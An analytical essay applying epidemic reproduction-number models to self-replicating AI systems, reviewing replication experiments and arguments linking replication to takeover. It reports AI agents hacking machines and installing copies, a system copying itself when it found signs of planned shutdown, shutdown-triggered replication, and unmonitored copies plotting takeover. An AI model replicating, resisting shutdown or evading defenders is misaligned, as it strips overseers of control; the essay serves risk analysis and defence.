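# Why a replication rate above one does not by itself make AI copies a catastrophic danger

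## What a replication rate above one means

An AI system self-replicates when it sets up other running AI systems without a person directing the steps. Researchers also call this autonomous replication and adaptation. A system might steal the access keys to a paid AI service and start new agents there. It might also break into a computer and install a model that anyone can download, or copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) out of the company that holds them. Parts of this process already work in the laboratory. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help) that uses a language model to plan its attacks. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of the AI company Anthropic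 judged that small models may be months away from replicating across household devices such as television boxes.

Much of the worry about such systems concerns a threshold. The number of copies tends to rise if each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy before it disappears, and tends to fall if each produces fewer than one. Some writers on AI risk treat crossing that threshold as the start of catastrophe. Demographers used this average to count offspring long before AI existed, and epidemiologists adopted it in the 1950s to count infections, so there is a long record of what people can and cannot infer from it.

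### Copies and the reproduction number

A copy is one running AI system that can help create further running systems, so a file of weights on a disk does not count. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, call a copy a "unit". Under their definition, moving weights, seizing a computer or restarting a system somewhere else adds to the population only if it results in a further active system that can join in later attempts at replication. A controller and its subagents count as one copy if they act as one. A new member need not be an exact duplicate, and may even be an existing AI system that the population recruits.

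How strictly we define a copy affects the replication rate. Suppose an agent puts its weights on a thousand hacked machines, but only two have the hardware to run the model. The agent has made two copies, and counting files or hacked machines would overstate its replication by a factor of five hundred.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that one copy creates before someone shuts it down or it stops for some other reason. Crawley and Tanaka never use the symbol, but R follows in a line or two from the simpler of their two models, in which copies act independently. They divide time into intervals, each as long as an average attempt to add copies. In every interval each copy makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ copies on average. Over the same interval a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears, perhaps because a stolen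 credential expires or a defender finds them. A population of N copies therefore gains κqN and loses μN, and with τ for the length of an interval,

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The solution is exponential growth when κq is larger than μ and exponential decline when it is smaller. Crawley and Tanaka express the boundary as a critical success probability, μ/κ. To get R from the same terms, note that if a fraction μ of copies vanishes in each interval, the average copy lasts 1/μ intervals. It adds κq copies in each of them. So

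R = κq/μ,

and R is above one exactly when q is above the critical value. N does not appear in the condition: a thousand independent copies grow or shrink by the same percentage as ten. (That changes once copies collaborate, which is the case the paper's second model treats.)

### The same R at different speeds

R is the number of copies produced per copy and has no unit of time. In this model, the population grows at a rate of κq − μ per interval, and its doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by that rate.

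Two populations of replicators can have the same replication rate, R, and grow at very different speeds. For example, two replicators might both succeed in 30% of their attempts. The first adds 0.5 copies per success and loses 10% of its copies in each interval, so its average copy lasts 10 intervals and adds 0.15 copies in each, which gives R = 1.5. The second adds 2 copies per success and loses 40% of its copies in each interval, so its average copy lasts 2.5 intervals and adds 0.6 copies in each, which also gives R = 1.5. But the first population doubles in about 13.9 intervals and the second in about 3.5. After 50 intervals, the first has grown about 12-fold and the second about 22,000-fold.

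The length of an interval is also unknown. The slower replicator doubles in about half a day if an attempt takes an hour, but in three months if an attempt takes a week. The reproduction number used in epidemiology, R, has the same limitation. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) write in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* that R "encodes no temporal information". In the simplest epidemic model, they explain, the growth rate is R − 1 divided by the mean generation time, which is the average delay between one infection and the infections it causes. The UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2022) gives the example of two diseases that both have R = 2, one of which takes years to pass from a person to the next two and the other days.

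For AI systems, the delay may depend little on the model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between the memories of existing AI agents. It infects agents rather than copying them, but the same arithmetic applies. The median delay between one infection and the next was ten time steps for every model in the experiment, mainly because the schedule gave agents turns at that pace. For replicators on household devices, slow hardware would probably determine the delay. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. Going from one copy to a million takes twenty doublings, so at three days per doubling it would take two months of uninterrupted growth, which would give defenders considerable time to act.

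### Dying out by chance

R is an average, so a population that starts from one copy may die out early even when R is above one. The first copy can lose its access before it makes a second.

This risk can be calculated in a birth-and-death process, a textbook model in which each copy produces new copies one at a time and disappears, both at constant rates. With R = 1.5, a copy's next event is a birth with probability 0.6 and a loss with probability 0.4. The line descending from one copy eventually dies out if the copy disappears before reproducing, or if it reproduces and both resulting lines die out. The probability x of this therefore satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.6x². The solution below one is x = 2/3, so two out of three such lines die out even though R is well above one. In general, the probability is 1/R when R is above one.

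The chance of extinction falls quickly as the number of starting copies rises. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, give the chance of extinction from I starting cases as (1/R) to the power I. At R = 1.5, the lines from ten starting copies all die out with a probability of about 1.7%. At R = 1.1 the probability is still 39%, and it takes 49 copies to bring it under 1%. Ten separate escapes of one copy each have the same chance of all dying out as a single escape of ten, so chance extinction is poor protection against repeated escapes. The formula assumes that each copy's line survives or dies out independently. If ten copies run on stolen accounts at one cloud provider, the provider may shut them all down when it notices, and the chance of extinction is then closer to that of a single copy.

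Uneven spreading also raises the odds of extinction. If each success of the faster replicator above brings exactly two copies at once and R stays at 1.5, a line from one copy dies out with a probability of 76%, against 67% when copies arrive singly. Epidemiologists measure this unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k, which is small when a few cases cause most of the transmission. Hartfield and Alizon compare the 1966 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham (R about 1.6, k = 0.65) with the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore (R about 1.63, k = 0.16). The chance of extinction fell below 0.1% at about 9 infected people for smallpox and about 27 for SARS. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, too, a few agents did most of the spreading. Replicators may well behave similarly, since a copy on a well-connected server has far more chances to spread than one on a television box.

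A surviving line looks more alarming than the average line. The growth equation averages over all lines, including those that die out. At R = 1.5, two thirds of lines die out, so the survivors end up about three times as large as the equation predicts. An investigator who first sees a replicator after it has established itself will tend to overestimate how reliably replicators take off.

A population with R below one is certain to die out eventually, but it can still produce many copies first. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (2009) gives the mean size of an outbreak from one case as 1/(1 − R), which is ten cases at R = 0.9. If ten thousand copies were released at that rate, about a hundred thousand would run in total before the last one stopped.

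### Where growth ends

In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, a growing population grows forever because κ and μ are constant. They acknowledge this, and note that κ should fall as the population rises if computing power, credentials or recruitable systems run short. Such shortages would occur, because a replicator can spread only to its susceptible pool, the machines or accounts it could run on but has not yet reached. As the pool shrinks, more attempts reach machines that already have a copy or were secured after losing one, so R falls.

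How far a replicator gets before that stops it depends on R in a way that has a short derivation, which *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* sets out for diseases. Let A be the share of the pool that the replicator reaches in the end, and let the pool hold M machines. The AM copies each make R successful transmissions on average (counting those wasted on machines already reached), so the average machine receives RA of them. If they fall at random, the chance that a given machine receives none is e^(−RA). Those are the machines that escape, and so

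1 − A = e^(−RA).

If we start from A = 1 and substitute repeatedly, we find that the replicator reaches about 18% of the pool at R = 1.1 and about 58% at R = 1.5.

Growth reverses well before that. If R starts at 1.5, each copy makes on average exactly one successor once a third of the pool is gone, and the number of running copies then starts to fall. The replicator takes another quarter of the pool during this decline, because the remaining copies and their descendants keep making new ones, though too few to replace those lost. The copies also don't all run at the same time. *Epidemic interventions* (Gog and Hollingsworth, 2021) gives the peak of the standard epidemic model as 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, so at R = 1.5 no more than about 6% of the pool hosts a running copy at any one time.

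All this assumes that a machine can't be infected again after it loses its copy. But owners often wipe a machine and put it back into use with the same flaw. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, models this situation, in which the infection persists indefinitely at a steady level. In the simple case, that level is a share 1 − 1/R of the pool, so for R = 1.5, a third of the machines are infected at any given time.

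| R at the start | Chance that a line from one copy dies out | Share of pool reached in the end, if machines stay closed | Largest share running at once, if machines stay closed | Standing share, if machines can be retaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 18% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 58% | 6% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 94% | 30% | 67% |

The table gives shares of the pool, so the number of copies depends on the pool's size. At an R of 1.5, an outbreak produces around 580 copies in total if the pool holds a thousand machines, and around 5.8 million if it holds ten million.

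A conventional worm's pool is fairly well defined because the program carries a fixed list of software flaws and can infect only machines that have them. An AI replicator's pool is less definite, since it can refill as new flaws come to light. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could read public security notices while it ran, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws became public only after its model's training had ended. Hardware requirements, however, limit the pool. Guan and colleagues used a model that needs a data-centre graphics processor, and only 5 of their 33 machines represented hosts with one; the others had to send their queries to a machine that did. Smaller models can run on more machines. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of nine types of hardware.

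### R belongs to a replicator in a place

Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) argue in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R depends on how often carriers meet potential hosts, which varies with population density, social organisation and season, so it isn't a fixed property of a disease or a worm. Feasible estimates for measles alone run from 3.7 to 203.3. They add that R measures neither the speed of an epidemic nor the severity of the disease.

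Epidemiologists therefore distinguish two numbers. The basic reproduction number, R0, assumes that every potential host is susceptible. The effective reproduction number, R, accounts for hosts who are immune at the time, so vaccination lowers it. Patching software protects a pool of machines from a replicator roughly as vaccination protects a population from a disease. In Gog and Hollingsworth's equations with R0 = 1.5, patching a quarter of the machines before the replicator arrives lowers R to about 1.13 and cuts the share of the pool it finally reaches from 58% to 16%. Patching a third of them prevents the outbreak.

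In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, a defender can change any of the quantities in κq/μ. Patching lowers q, limits on how many agents one stolen account may start lower κ, and takedowns raise μ. For the slower of the two replicators described earlier, defenders can bring the replication rate below one by cutting the success rate from 30% to below 20%, or by raising losses from 10% of copies per interval to above 15%. The faster one needs the same proportional change, but its defenders have to raise losses from 40% of copies per interval to above 60%, and they have about a quarter of the time to learn how.

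*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies epidemic models to groups of AI agents that go wrong together, therefore calls R0 "a deployment parameter to estimate" and warns against reading it off a benchmark. The same caution applies to laboratory worms. Guan and colleagues gave every machine in their network at least one exploitable flaw and installed no antivirus software or active firewall, because they wanted to test the agent's reasoning rather than its stealth. The worm spread steadily at first, then slowed as it ran out of easy machines. If the same agent picked targets at random on a network where only one machine in ten had a flaw it could use, q would fall roughly tenfold, which alone would reduce an R of 5 to about 0.5.

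## The argument from growth to catastrophe, premise by premise

Suppose that a replicator gets past all of these obstacles, and that its R on real networks, with real defenders, is 1.5. The argument that catastrophe follows has five steps:

1. Each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before it disappears.
2. So the population of copies grows.
3. So it becomes large.
4. So nobody can remove it.
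5. So it can do catastrophic harm, and it will.

Catastrophic harm means mass death, or a lasting loss of human control over essential institutions such as governments and power grids. Most harm from malicious software is far less severe. A program that hijacks home computers to send spam may cost a lot of money, but its victims recover and ordinary defences can deal with it.

A population with an R above one grows as long as conditions hold steady and it survives its first few generations. Every later step in the argument needs at least one more premise. Writers who make the argument rarely state all of these premises, and some go from replication to catastrophe in one sentence.

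### Replication as a red line

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University make the boldest version of the argument in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told two AI systems, built on models from Meta and Alibaba, to each make a working copy of itself on the computer it was running on. Each succeeded in at least five of ten trials. They warn that if society remains unaware of the danger, humans will eventually lose control of such systems, which will take over more computers and "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings".

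In AI policy, a red line is something that developers should not let their systems do. A useful red line comes before the danger, so that there is still time to act after a system crosses it. Replication could therefore be a sensible red line even if it does no harm in itself.

The experiment does little to support the prediction about an AI species. The researchers owned the computers, gave the instruction and made no attempt to hunt down the copies, so they measured a success probability, q, in a setting where the loss rate, μ, was zero. The trials therefore don't show the argument's starting premise, that R is above one outside the laboratory. Pan and colleagues cite Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* for the idea that copies would collude against people.

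The same group was more guarded a few months later in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which found that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could replicate. The group wrote that replication could pose existential risks if people fail to control it well, and that the early warning gives governments time to prepare. On this account, replication is a precursor of catastrophe, but most of the steps between the two have not been established.

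Grey and Segerie (2025) write in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* that autonomous replication poses an existential risk because it could permanently end human control over AI systems. In their account, once a system replicates reliably, shutting down servers no longer stops it. The copies that hide best and earn the most money leave the most descendants, until people can no longer restore oversight.

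"Loss of control" can mean either that nobody can switch off every copy of an AI system or that people lose control of their own institutions. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "existential" for harm from which humanity never recovers, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and only the loss of institutions comes close to that. If nobody could switch off a population of copies, but all it did was mine cryptocurrency on stolen hardware, it would be out of control but only a nuisance. Using the same phrase for both situations makes step four of the argument seem to establish catastrophe already.

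Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, has made a short and a long version of the argument. In May 2026 his group published an experiment in which AI agents hacked into computers, installed working copies there and had the copies do the same. Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as saying that the world is fast approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", since it could copy itself to thousands of computers. This short version covers only the first four steps of the argument.

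Ladish discussed the rest of the argument in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. He said that to control the world, AI agents would have to run their whole physical supply chain, from mines to chip factories, or get people to run it for them, and keep anyone from stopping them in the meantime. He described ways this might happen, such as agents earning enough money to hire the people they need, but all of them depend on agents that are very good at strategy, persuasion or business. If models improve only gradually, he expects AI worms to take over poorly secured computers but fail against well-defended ones until models surpass people at strategy and coordination. So Ladish, too, treats replication as a precursor, and he is unusually explicit about what else has to happen.

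### When nobody can remove the copies

A growing population becomes large only if R stays above one for long enough, and the pool of computers it can run on may be too small for that. Ladish pointed out in the *Cognitive Revolution* interview that most computers a hacker might break into at random have no chip fit to run a capable model. He estimated that millions of computers do, out of billions. A replicator would have to search for them, though he thought it could shorten the search by attacking software developers who already have access to them.

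Larger populations may also lose a greater share of their copies because defenders detect them more easily, as Crawley and Tanaka note. The slower of the two replicators described earlier gains 15% per interval and loses 10%, so its R starts at 1.5. If every additional thousand copies raises the loss rate by one percentage point, growth stops at 5,000 copies, where gains and losses balance.

A population's size does not by itself make it impossible to remove, because removal depends on the rates of gain and loss. Suppose defenders raise that replicator's losses to 30% per interval while its gains stay at 15%. R is then 0.5, and a population of a thousand shrinks to a single copy in about 46 intervals. A population of a million, though a thousand times larger, takes only twice as long, about 92 intervals.

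This assumes that defenders can keep removing 30% of the copies however many there are. A manufacturer can do that if it sends a security update to every device it has sold, but a team that has to telephone the owner of each machine can't. Suppose such a team removes a thousand copies per interval on top of the ordinary 10% loss. The population would otherwise grow by 5% per interval, so the team wins if it starts when there are fewer than 20,000 copies and loses if there are more. In this case, a large enough population is impossible to remove, but only because the defenders' capacity is fixed.

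So the missing premise is that each copy takes work to remove and that defenders can't expand or automate this work quickly enough. There is reason to think this could be true. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a Palisade run in which an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and crossed borders as easily as it moved between neighbouring machines. Police forces have to ask one another for help, which takes time for each country and often for each case.

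Copies might also respond to attempts at removal. In one test, Pan and colleagues added code to make a system replicate whenever it received a shutdown signal. The original stopped, but a new copy kept running with the same code. If half of all shutdowns trigger a successful replication, defenders need twice as many shutdowns to reduce the number of copies by the same amount. Cutting the power avoids this problem because the system gets no warning, but few defenders can do that to a machine in someone else's house.

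In the same interview, Ladish brought up the common objection that people could just unplug a rogue AI. If it were running on a million computers, he said, they might have to shut down the internet to stop it, which he called terrifying but perhaps possible. His answer suggests that when an AI is said to be impossible to remove, this often means that removing it would cause more disruption than people would accept. They would accept more disruption to prevent greater harm. Governments are unlikely to disconnect a country to stop advertising fraud, but they might do it to stop an attack on the water supply. A population of AI copies may therefore survive because it does little damage.

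A few dozen well-hidden copies may outlast a million conspicuous ones. If the copies run on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), defenders might remove them all, only for somebody to start a new one the next day. A large population is neither necessary nor sufficient for persistence, so whether a high R leads to persistence depends on the defenders, the available hiding places and the people who release replicators.

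### What persistence adds

A population of AI copies that nobody can remove is worse than one that people can remove, even if it is harmless at present. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the AI testing organisation METR, explains why in terms of the harm that testers can rule out. As long as a developer can withdraw a model, testers need to estimate only what it could do before it is withdrawn. Once copies spread beyond human control, testers have to allow for years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

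Kinniment and colleagues explain that the copies could use those years to pay for faster hardware, train themselves further, write better software to direct their own work, and possibly train more advanced successors. They could also concentrate on a skill that matters for catastrophic harm, such as designing biological weapons. Even crude crimes like ransomware and blackmail could do significant harm if many copies committed them.

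The ability to shut a system down limits the harm it can do, and replication raises that limit. This argument is sound, but a higher limit means only that testers can rule out fewer harmful outcomes, not that those outcomes are likely.

An invented example shows how much persistence can matter. Suppose each copy has a one in 100 million chance, each year it runs, of carrying out a catastrophic attack. If defenders remove 100,000 such copies after a month, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 0.008%. If the copies run for ten years, it's about 1%, or 120 times as high.

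If each copy has no chance of success, however, the total chance stays at zero no matter how long the copies keep trying. Adding up the chances also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model may all get stuck at the same point. If the task is beyond the model, a million attempts may achieve little more than one.

Growth does give AI copies time to become more capable, because the model they run on could change. Palisade also tested agents powered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, whose weights the researchers didn't have. Ladish explained in the interview that those agents installed an open-weight model called Qwen on the computers they hacked, so the new copies ran on a different model from the agent that made them. A population that survived for three years could likewise switch to the best open-weight model available by then.

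This is the best reason to worry about a population of weak copies. Its strength depends on what the old population would have that a new one would lack. If someone released a new replicator built on the same improved model and it doubled every three days, it would grow from one copy to 100,000 in about 50 days. In numbers alone, three years of survival would give the old population a head start of about seven weeks. The old population might also have money, stolen passwords and positions in networks whose owners had since fixed the original flaw, and these could matter much more than the head start. It also wouldn't need anyone to release it again. But the easier replication is, the less the survival of any one population matters, because a new one could soon grow as large.

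Persistence doesn't supply a motive either. The researchers at Fudan and Palisade mostly told their systems to replicate, and Ladish described his group's work as a test of capability, not inclination. In one scenario in the later Fudan paper, however, Pan and colleagues gave a system an unrelated task, and it copied itself to another device when it found signs that people intended to shut it down. That suggests a motive to keep running. A system with such a motive might steal computing power or commit crimes to pay for more, but it would need further reasons to kill people or take over a government.

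Some remarks that seem to infer catastrophe directly from replication also include, as conditions, the other premises the argument needs. Grey and Segerie quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that people would have "basically no ability to stop" a model bent on destroying humanity. He was describing what would happen if a powerful model that acts as an agent wanted to do this.

Even if AI copies have no motive to do harm, people can order them to do it. The experts Live Science consulted for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents than about AI getting out of control on its own. The likely harm from criminal use depends on what the criminals want, which is usually money.

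In a late 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named rogue replication as one of two "precursors" to a significant risk of AI takeover. The other was AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. By METR's definition, a system capable of rogue replication can acquire the resources it needs to operate independently of people, keep them and evade shutdown.

METR concentrated on these two abilities because it thought the overall risk of takeover was probably low as long as AI systems had neither. That is a reason to test for replication, since systems that can't replicate lack one important route to takeover. But showing that systems can replicate doesn't establish that a takeover would follow, which depends on the rest of the argument. METR also noted that AI might contribute to a takeover without either ability, for example by sabotaging work inside the companies that build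 it.

At the time, METR judged it very unlikely that OpenAI's agents would reach the threshold within six months. Agents did worse in messy real settings than on tests, and a rogue replicator would also have to deal with police and fraud investigators. The forecast period ended in spring 2026. METR has since studied whether models could start rogue deployments inside AI companies, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes.

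Those deployments might not need to grow. Ladish suggested in the *Cognitive Revolution* interview that a few thousand unmonitored copies could be enough to plan the takeover of an AI company, because their main advantage would be that nobody could read their reasoning. If he is right, the most dangerous population may be one that stops replicating early to avoid attention, which would keep its R at or below one for most of its existence.

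### Four things that R leaves out

Anyone who wants to know whether a population of copies could cause a catastrophe has to ask four questions that R doesn't answer:

- What can a single copy accomplish on its own, with the hardware it has? This is its per-copy capability.
- Do the copies coordinate, by dividing up work, sharing what they learn and following a common plan?
- What goals do they pursue, and would those goals lead them to do harm on a large scale?
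- What resources do they control, including money, computing power, passwords and physical equipment?

Multiplying a population's grades on each question into a single danger score can produce rankings that depend on how the grades are numbered. Suppose one population gets the top grade for capability and the bottom grade for coordination, and another gets the second-lowest grade for both. If the grades run from 1 to 5, the first population scores 5 and the second scores 4. If the same grades run from 0 to 4, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, so the ranking reverses even though the populations are the same.

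Better measurements of the four factors wouldn't solve the problem, because the factors don't combine by multiplication. Some can replace others. For example, a copy that can carry out an attack alone doesn't need to coordinate. Some tasks also have a minimum requirement, and copies just below it achieve nothing, however much money they have. Finally, the factors affect one another. A more capable copy can steal more and use the proceeds to rent hardware that runs a more capable model, so grading each factor separately would count the same advantage more than once.

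Goals are the least suited to a score because they determine what a population does with its abilities and aren't a quantity. A copy with no wish to hurt anyone could still crash a hospital's computers by using too much of their memory, yet a zero for harmful goals would make the whole product zero. The four questions work better as a checklist, where an investigator uses a worrying answer to one to decide which of the others to look at next.

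### Two populations with the same R

Suppose 100,000 weak copies run on household devices such as television boxes, and 200 strong copies run inside critical systems such as the control networks of power companies. Both groups have R = 1.5. For simplicity, assume each copy makes its successors after the same delay and then disappears.

One generation later, there are 150,000 weak copies and 300 strong ones. In both populations, defenders have to cut replication by more than a third to reverse the growth. If investigators knew only these figures, they would probably start with the weak copies on the television boxes, which are 500 times as numerous and grew by 50,000 in one generation.

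Applying the checklist suggests that weak copies would not be a catastrophic danger even if their number grew. A weak copy runs a small model on slow hardware. It might write convincing scam messages and try common passwords on other devices in the same home, but it can't break into a well-defended network. Its main resources are a home internet connection and whatever the device's camera and microphone pick up. Together, the copies could knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. They would need a communication channel to agree on the target, and defenders who found that channel could block it or use it to trace the copies.

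A strong copy can understand the software that controls a power station and find unreported flaws in it. It already has access to equipment that millions of people depend on. The 200 copies need little coordination if one of them can cause a blackout alone. A common plan could still make things much worse, because engineers who can restart one power station may struggle to restart thirty at once.

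Reducing R also helps less against the strong copies. The harm from the weak copies rises roughly in line with their number, so pushing R below one makes the problem shrink from then on. The strong copies could do their damage before making a single successor. Bringing their R down to 0.5 would prevent a larger outbreak later, but it would do nothing about the 200 already in place. Some diseases similarly kill many of the people they infect while spreading poorly. Defenders would need to remove those copies from the control networks, or switch the equipment to manual control, before working on the growth rate.

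Multiplying number by capability gives the same score, 100,000, to 100,000 weak copies and to 200 strong copies that are each 500 times as capable. But sending more scam messages does not give the weak copies control of a power station unless one of the messages happens to fool an engineer who has access.

Differences in goals could reverse the ranking again. If the strong copies in the control networks are trying only to keep running, they have a reason to leave the electricity supply alone, because they depend on it. They might run for years without anyone noticing a fault, though a mistake or a change of goal could still do great damage. If a criminal gang controls the weak copies on household devices, meanwhile, it may use them every day to empty bank accounts. In that case the weak copies do more harm as long as nothing changes, but the strong copies pose nearly all of the catastrophic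 risk.

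## What replication experiments have and have not measured

Those two populations and their R of 1.5 are invented. To measure R for a real replicator, researchers would have to follow a group of copies from when each starts until it disappears, and count the new copies each makes. Most experiments on AI replication have measured something simpler, such as how often a system manages to make one copy or how many machines it reaches before the test ends.

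### From separate skills to a complete copy

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's control, installing a model on new computers, and keeping it running there for long periods. The last ability affects how quickly copies disappear, which later experiments mostly did not measure. Five leading models succeeded at many components of replication, but the researchers concluded that none was yet a credible threat.

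RepliBench scored each task separately, so its results can overstate how well a system would do at the whole process. A system that succeeds at each of four stages 80% of the time gets through all four only 41% of the time. A common way of reporting the scores is also generous, because it counts a task as passed if any of several tries succeeds. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten tries at each task. A model with only a 7% chance of success on each try would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

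Air and colleagues ran the Palisade experiment of May 2026, which tested the whole replication process at once. They put an AI agent on one machine, connected it to a second machine with a security flaw, and told it to break in and set up a working copy there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

| Model | Successes in runs where the model did not refuse | Success rate | Success rate counting refusals as failures | Average attempts per copy made |
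|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% | – |
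| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% | 3.0 |

The Qwen models are open-weight, and the number after the hyphen gives their size in billions of parameters. The samples are small. For Qwen3.6-27B, 16 successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%. Even so, Claude Opus's rise from a 6% success rate in the May 2025 version to 81% in the February 2026 version is too large to be noise.

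Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their main figures because they want to measure what the models can do. That is reasonable if the concern is criminals, who can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing. But when a replicator runs an unmodified model, any copy that refuses to continue makes no further copies.

The researchers also tested whether new copies could copy themselves. They saved a successful copy and used it as the attacker in a second stage, where Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs. They then did the same for a third stage, where it succeeded in 6%. Each stage had different targets, so the falling rates don't establish that copies get worse with each generation. The 6% leaves out the 327 of 421 third-stage runs in which the model refused. Its six successes are 1.4% of all 421 runs.

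In the chain from Canada to India, Qwen3.6-27B produced three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes from a single instruction, before the researchers ended the test. This showed that copies can reproduce over several generations. But each copy had exactly one target within reach, so the replication rate could not exceed one, however good the model was.

The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw, lacked defensive software and had hardware that could run the model, and the agent's instructions named the machine to attack. In Landymore's article, a critic named O'Reilly compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They expect that a replicator's main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable hardware that it can reach and break into. They didn't test this.

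Another objection, which experts raised with Live Science, is that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. The largest Qwen model in the experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine wherever companies run AI models. They add that a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas the median company takes ten days to notice an intrusion. Both sides are guessing how long a copy would last, and the experiment couldn't measure this because nobody was trying to remove the copies.

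### Why a success rate is not R

In the formula R = κq/μ, a success rate gives only the value of q. Palisade's set-up fixed κ, the number of copies per success, at one and the loss rate μ at zero. R then depends on how many attempts a copy gets before it disappears, which the experiment could not measure.

Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in one attempt out of three. If each copy lasted for one attempt, R would be 0.33 and the copies would soon die out. If each lasted for three attempts, R would be one. A copy that made an attempt every hour for ten days, the median time to detection that Air and colleagues cite, would make 240 attempts and produce 80 successors.

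That last figure holds only if there is an endless supply of machines as easy as Palisade's. If only one machine in a thousand were suitable and the agent spent an hour on each of the others, the same copy would make an average of 0.08 successors in ten days, even with a 33% success rate on suitable targets.

R can fall when the success rate rises. An agent that attacks more aggressively may break into more machines but also set off more alarms. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.4 per interval while the loss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, R falls from 2 to about 1.3.

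The 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 does not apply to the copies it makes, because the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen rather than copies of themselves. The version they installed, Qwen3.5-122B, has a success rate of only 19%. If every agent gets four attempts, the original Claude agent makes about 3.2 copies on average, but each of those makes fewer than 0.8. Each later generation is therefore smaller on average, and the spread ends after an average of about 14 new copies. Using 81% for every generation would give an R of 3.2 and wrongly predict endless growth.

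### What a finished outbreak can reveal

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, large enough for the worm to branch. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm found weaknesses in 31.3 places, gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five.

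Averaging the number of machines each copy infected can't give R for such a result, because the average depends only on the final count of infected machines. Suppose a run ends with 21 infected machines, including the one where the worm started. Each of the other 20 caught the worm from exactly one machine, so the machines made 20 infections between them, and the average is 20/21, or about 0.95.

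For an outbreak that starts from one machine and ends with n infected, the average number of new infections per infected machine is always (n − 1)/n. If the outbreak stops at 21 machines, the average is 0.95, whether the worm was weak and got lucky or was powerful and ran out of targets. An outbreak that infected a million machines would average 0.999999. Pooling runs doesn't help either, since 15 runs with Guan and colleagues' average result contain 306 new infections among 321 machines, which is again 0.95.

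The average doesn't show how the outbreak developed. Suppose the first machine infects three others, those three infect six, the six infect seven, and the seven infect four, which infect nobody. The 21 machines average just under one successor each, but the averages for successive generations are 3, 2, about 1.2, about 0.6 and zero. R for a worm entering a fresh network is somewhere near the early values. The later copies lower the overall average because they had few targets left or too little time.

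Two more plausible shortcuts for estimating R also fail. The first assumes that each generation was larger than the last by the same factor, which would have to be about 1.5 to produce 20 new infections over five generations. But the worm slowed down as the easy machines ran out, so the factor wasn't constant. The same totals would also result if the first copy infected 16 machines and one of those began a chain of four single infections. The second shortcut puts the share of the network the worm reached, 62%, into the equation for the final size of an outbreak, which gives an R of about 1.6. That equation describes an outbreak that ends because its copies disappear, but Guan and colleagues' copies stayed in place until the researchers ended the run. The near agreement between the two estimates therefore doesn't support either one.

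The seven-day runs are still useful because Guan and colleagues recorded which machine infected which. If the record includes times, an analyst could assume a removal time and count only the successors that each early copy made before then. If early copies made one successor every two days, R would be 0.5 against defenders who remove each copy after one day, and 5 against defenders who take ten. The analyst could therefore estimate how quickly defenders need to remove copies, at least on a network as unprotected as this one.

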